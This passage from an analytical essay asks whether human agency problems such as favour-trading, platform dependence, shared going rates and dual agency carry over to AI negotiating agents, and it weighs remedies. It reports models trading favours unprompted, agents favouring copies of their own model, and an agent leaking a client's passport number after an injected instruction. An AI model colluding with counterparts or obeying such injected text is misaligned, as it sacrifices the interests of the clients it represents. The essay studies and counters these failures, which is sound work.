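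The counterpart can also build up an advantage, since differences in information can widen over repeated dealings, as the Gradient Institute notes. If a retailer's agent has bargained with the same shopping agent on behalf of 10,000 customers, it will have learned when the shopping agent usually gives in. The next customer then gets a worse deal, even though her own agent has done nobody a favour. A human buyer's agent can likewise learn to recognise a bluff, but the retailer's agent would learn much faster because every customer's copy of the shopping agent bluffs in the same way.

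### Favours in the inequality

The favour model needs two delegates who remember each other and expect to meet again. Granting a favour then pays when

k ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] · (g − k)/2

Here g is the receiver's gain, δ is today's value of a dollar due next period, and the giver's cost k is a share s of the client's loss L plus a chance p of a penalty F. In the human example, the client lost $5,000, the giver faced a 1% chance of a $10,000 penalty, and the receiver gained $400.

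| Delegate | Cost of the favour (k) | Does the favour pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Human agent with 1.5% of the price | $175 | Yes, if δ is at least 0.61 |
| AI agent with the same stake but no memory across deals | $175 | No, because δ is effectively 0 |
| AI agent with no stake and no penalty (s = 0) | $0 | It costs nothing, whether or not the agents meet again |
| AI agent that bears the whole loss (s = 1) | $5,100 | No, at any δ |

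If neither agent remembers earlier deals, a concession today can't affect how the other agent behaves next time, so later deals have no weight in the decision. This is the same as setting δ to zero. The right-hand side of the inequality is then zero, and neither agent can gain by doing a favour that leaves it worse off in the current deal. In the one experiment that removed memory of earlier rounds, GLM-5.3 stopped trading favours over the shared computer, which is consistent with this.

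The memory also has to carry over from one client to the next. If an assistant keeps separate notes for each user, it can remember that another agent once gave way, but it can only return the favour at the same user's expense. That user also got the earlier benefit, so she is in the same position as Galanter's insurance company. A human lawyer still remembers past favours when he takes on the next client's case. A supplier would have to build that ability into an AI delegate, by pooling memories across clients or by training new versions on old negotiations.

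An agent that has no stake and faces no penalty loses nothing by giving away the client's $5,000. It needs no promise of a favor in return and may do the same for a stranger. What it does depends on its training. An agent on a flat subscription comes close to this case, except that its supplier may lose the customer if she finds out. The harm could be large, but it would be a one-sided agency problem, because replacing the familiar counterpart with a stranger would not reduce it.

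At the other extreme, an agent that bears the whole loss pays $5,100 for a favour worth $400 to the other side, and no number of future meetings can make up the difference. A much smaller stake, such as a 20% success fee, is also enough because it raises the cost to $1,100. Training could have the same effect if it makes an agent treat the client's losses as its own. In this example, counting each dollar the client loses as a 6-cent loss of its own is enough to stop the favours.

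(This assumes that the receiving agent gains only the $400. If it also counts its own client's $5,000 as a gain, g rises to $5,400 and favours pay once δ reaches 0.97, which means expecting about 34 more deals. Clients would then lose little on average, since each would be as likely to receive the $5,000 as to give it up.)

Cheap effort also leaves AI agents less to gain from trading favours. If a quick agreement saves an agent's supplier only $2 in computing, instead of $400 worth of work, a favour is worthwhile only if it costs the giver less than $2. On a $5,000 concession, a giver with a stake above 0.04% would lose more than that, even with no penalty. AI agents are more likely to trade favours over something that is scarce for them too, such as a place in the queue for a shared machine.

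### Identities an agent can drop

An agent can return a favour only if it can recognise who granted it. Software agents can change their names and start again after a betrayal more easily than lawyers can. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, ask when the fear of losing a good reputation is enough to keep such agents honest.

In their model, a reputation consists of a rating and the length of the record behind it. Both bring in business. In each period the agent either serves its customers honestly, for a fee, or takes part of the money they have entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged or new identity. If we leave out the cost of doing good work and of tying up a deposit, cheating brings in more than honesty in the current period when

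(θ − f − d) · v > R

Here v is the money the agent handles, θ is the share of v it could take, f is its fee, d is the deposit it forfeits for cheating (also a share of v), and R is the cost of starting again.

For example, an agent might handle $10,000 a month, charge 4% and be able to take 30%. It has posted no deposit, and starting again under a new name would cost $500. Cheating would bring in $2,500 after that cost, compared with $400 for a month of honest work. The difference of $2,100 is a little over five months of fees, so cheating pays if the agent can rebuild its business in less time. A deposit of 21% of the money handled would remove the immediate gain. An agent that handles only $1,000 a month could take just $300, which wouldn't cover the cost of starting again. A better reputation therefore increases both what an agent could lose by cheating and how much it could take.

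The agent's loss also depends on whether the market connects the misconduct to its name. If the agent keeps the same identity and each new rating has a weight of 10%, a single rating of zero lowers an average of 0.90 to 0.81, whereas the agent would lose its whole record by abandoning that identity.

The model covers agents that steal, and customers eventually notice theft. A client whose agent conceded $5,000 as a favour would probably still give it the top rating, so her rating would not discourage the next favour. Ratings from counterparts could make matters worse, because an agent that made concessions to everyone would collect excellent ones.

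A persistent identity discourages an agent from cheating its clients openly, because the agent can't escape the consequences, but it also lets two agents recognise each other and keep count of favours. Disposable identities make it harder for agents to trade favours, but also harder to hold them to account for anything else.

Systems that would give agents lasting identities are at an early stage. One proposal for the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-8004, would give each agent a permanent entry in a public registry, where its clients could leave feedback. Gatta and colleagues note that the entry identifies the software and not the person or company behind it. According to *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ERC-8004 and a companion standard for holding payment until an agent had done the work were both still drafts with limited use in early 2026. The payment standard's designers had counted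 over $3 million in payments between agents on one platform that lacked this protection, though nobody has audited that figure.

### Dependence on shops and platforms

Criminal defence lawyers depend on the court for their living. An AI agent does not earn a living, but its supplier may depend heavily on the companies the agent deals with.

A shopping agent needs access to retailers to be useful. Amazon blocks outside agents, and other retailers allow them varying degrees of access, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Suppose a third of what an agent's users buy comes from one large retailer. If the agent disputes every late delivery and claims every refund, the retailer can block it. The agent's supplier then has good reason to make it pursue fewer claims against that retailer than against a small shop that needs the traffic. Each user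 would lose a few refunds, and few would connect the loss to the supplier's wish to keep its access to the retailer's website.

The retailer doesn't have to promise anything or return a particular favour, just as a judge doesn't have to promise the next appointment to a lawyer who avoids trials. The agent doesn't need a memory, because its supplier can instruct it to be mild. A suitable test would compare how hard the same agent presses the same claim against a retailer that the supplier needs and against one that the supplier doesn't need.

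Shops may instead come to depend on an agent if it becomes popular enough. A shop that gets half its orders through one agent can't block it without risking those orders, so the agent's users might get better terms than they could alone. Those users might also find it hard to switch agents. The CMA warns that people may be unable to take their agent's memory of them to a competing service, which would weaken the threat of leaving that keeps a supplier loyal to its customers.

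### Going rates without acquaintance

Injury firms and insurance adjusters settled on going rates over years of dealing with each other, but AI agents can have them from the start. Two copies of one model, or two models trained on much the same text, will probably assign similar values to a used bicycle or a month's delay before they communicate.

The Gradient Institute expects agents from different organisations to rely on the same few commercial models, often without their owners knowing it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes shared models as a cause of collusion, because similar agents are more likely to arrive at the same strategy without discussing it. The paper cites a 2025 experiment by Keppo and colleagues in which AI agents colluded less when they were more numerous and more varied.

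That research mostly concerns sellers who keep prices high at the expense of customers. When a buyer's delegate and a seller's delegate share an idea of the right price, it favours neither side in an ordinary case. It puts clients with unusual cases at risk, like the woman whose injury firm used a formula that left out her back injury. An AI delegate may serve her better in one respect, because it can read her whole medical file in seconds, while a lawyer in a busy office may never open it. But this won't help her if the delegate still offers the usual amount for such claims.

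Going rates that come from a shared model could also be harder to escape than local ones. An accident victim who distrusts the going rate in one city can hire a lawyer from another, but a user who switches to a competing AI product may still get the same model.

### One model on both sides

A human dual agent knows both clients' secrets and earns twice the usual commission if the deal goes through. Neither has to be true when the same AI model acts for both sides. In Project Deal, each copy of Claude had its own client and instructions. Two copies without a shared memory are more like two agents with the same training than one agent with two clients.

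The company that runs both copies is a closer match. It may hold both sides' instructions and messages, and if it takes a percentage of completed sales, it gains from a sale at any price. Brokerages that took a cut of each commission had a similar reason to keep both sides of a sale in-house. The company would recreate this conflict of interest if it let one copy use what the other copy's client had said, or if it trained its agents to reach agreement whenever it ran both sides.

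Even without any such conflict, agents may favour others running on the same model, as they did when hiring in the *Diagon* market. If they also do this when bargaining, a client could lose money because the two agents share a model, even if they have never met. No human study has a good equivalent. In the comparison with an equally able stranger, the stranger would also have to be a different model.

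A client often can't find out whether this is happening. The Gradient Institute notes that an organisation can't see which model its counterparts use unless an agreement between them requires disclosure.

### Remedies for each mechanism

Idowu and colleagues list measures people have used against collusion, such as fines, rewards for informers and staff rotation, and suggest an AI version of each. Few of these suggestions have been tested on agents that act for opposing clients, and most would work against only one or two of the human mechanisms.

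Changing how the supplier is paid addresses the problem of small stakes and, to some extent, that of favours. A success fee of 20% makes it worthwhile to press for most further savings and makes large favours too expensive to grant. It doesn't help when an agent gives in because of its training, and a fee that depends on closing the deal brings back the incentive to close too early. Banning payments from the other side would remove the reason to steer clients towards shops that pay.

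Disclosure helps most with conflicts that a client can understand and avoid, such as when an agent's supplier also works for the other side or depends on it. CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) applies existing consumer law to AI agents. The law firm TLT interprets this guidance to mean that businesses should disclose commercial relationships that influence an agent's recommendations (*Agentic AI CMA publishes guidance on consumer law and DMCCA risks*). On 30 October 2026, four British regulators followed with a joint statement on how existing rules apply to personal AI agents, which CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* summarises. But disclosure can't do much about favours between agents, because neither agent's supplier may know of them.

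Rotation is meant to stop agents from trading favours. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing an agent's partners, replacing the model from time to time, or giving agents temporary names so that they can't form stable partnerships. This is much easier with software than with prosecutors. But it would also prevent agents from building the cooperative reputations that Gilson and Mnookin hoped would save clients money. Rotation also conflicts with penalties and public ratings, which depend on lasting identities. Idowu and colleagues mention that a developer could release a slightly altered "Model A.1" to escape a sanction on Model A. A marketplace could avoid the conflict by keeping a permanent private record of each agent while showing counterparts only a temporary name.

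Separate representation is the obvious answer to dual agency. Two copies of a model in different conversations already look separate to their clients, so for AI delegates it would have to mean separate suppliers, or at least separate memories and no common fee. Using different models would also weaken any tendency for a model to favor copies of itself. It would do less to counter shared going rates if the models had learned from the same data.

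Approval by the client is already common. Shoppers using ChatGPT confirmed each step, and *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that agents that shop through a web browser can place orders with Shopify merchants only after the buyer confirms. The Gradient Institute recommends client approval for large or irreversible deals, and a period in which either side can cancel. Approval should stop an agent from buying the wrong snowboard, but it would not have helped the seller in the invented house sale, who would gladly have approved $407,000.

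An outside auditor with access to both sides could do better. Idowu and colleagues suggest random audits that replay past dealings under changed conditions. An auditor could routinely rerun sales with an equally able but unfamiliar counterpart and see whether the price rises. The auditor would need the cooperation of both suppliers and should not answer to anyone who profits from the deals. Idowu and colleagues expect some systems to handle millions of interactions a day, so the auditor could check only a sample.

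Penalties for collusion and rewards for informers look weaker. Idowu and colleagues describe a simulation by Chica and colleagues in which collusion between pricing programs fell towards zero as the penalty rose. But those programs were learning from the penalties, whereas a fine would affect most AI delegates now on sale only through their suppliers, who may not know which part of the training caused the behaviour. Immunity for the first agent to report a bargain depends on the agent recognising the bargain as one, and agents might learn to collude and confess in turn to collect the reward.

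### Whether the human record misleads

There is a reasonable case that lawyers and brokers are poor precedents for AI delegates. A lawyer has a mortgage, friends at the courthouse and perhaps 30 more years of facing the same opponents. An AI agent has none of these, and its developer can test it in thousands of simulated deals before it acts for anyone. Some of its worst failures also have no close human counterpart. For example, an agent might hand over a client's passport number because the other side's message contained an official-looking instruction, which few lawyers would do.

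The Gradient Institute makes a similar point about human comparisons in general. An AI agent doesn't know an organisation's standards of conduct unless it is given them, faces no real consequences for breaking them, and may interpret a task in a way that no employee would. The same failure may therefore be much more or much less common among AI agents than among people.

Most of the mechanisms don't depend on human psychology. The companies that supply AI agents have costs to cut, fees to collect and partners they depend on, so they face many of the same incentives as brokerages and injury law firms. Where the agent's own conduct matters, recent models have traded favours without being told to, even though they have no personal finances or friendships. The size of the losses is harder to carry over. The half a percent lost to dual agency in American house sales is no basis for predicting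 what shared models will cost anyone. The human cases are more useful for deciding what to inspect first, namely how the supplier earns its money, whom it depends on and what information its agents keep from one client to the next.

The grades below are judgements about whether each mechanism would operate among AI delegates like those on sale in late 2026. They don't measure how much it would harm clients.

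| Mechanism | Transfer to AI delegates | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of the gain and costly effort | Conditional | Extra effort is cheap, so the problem depends on flat fees, limits on computing or a trained habit of finishing early |
| Superior information | Likely | Clients can read every message but still can't see what a better agent would have got |
| Reciprocal favours, no memory across clients | Unlikely | A concession can't bring a later return, so any costly favour is a pure loss |
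| Reciprocal favours, memory across clients | Conditional | Recent models trade favours unprompted, but agents must recognise each other and give little weight to the client's loss |
| Dependence on counterparts or platforms | Likely | Suppliers need access to shops and may earn fees from them, even though the agent itself needs no future work |
| Shared going rates | Likely | Agents built on the same or similar models can start with the same idea of a normal price |
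| Dual agency | Conditional | A shared model is not enough; the supplier must pool the two clients' information or profit from agreement, or the agents must favour their own kind |
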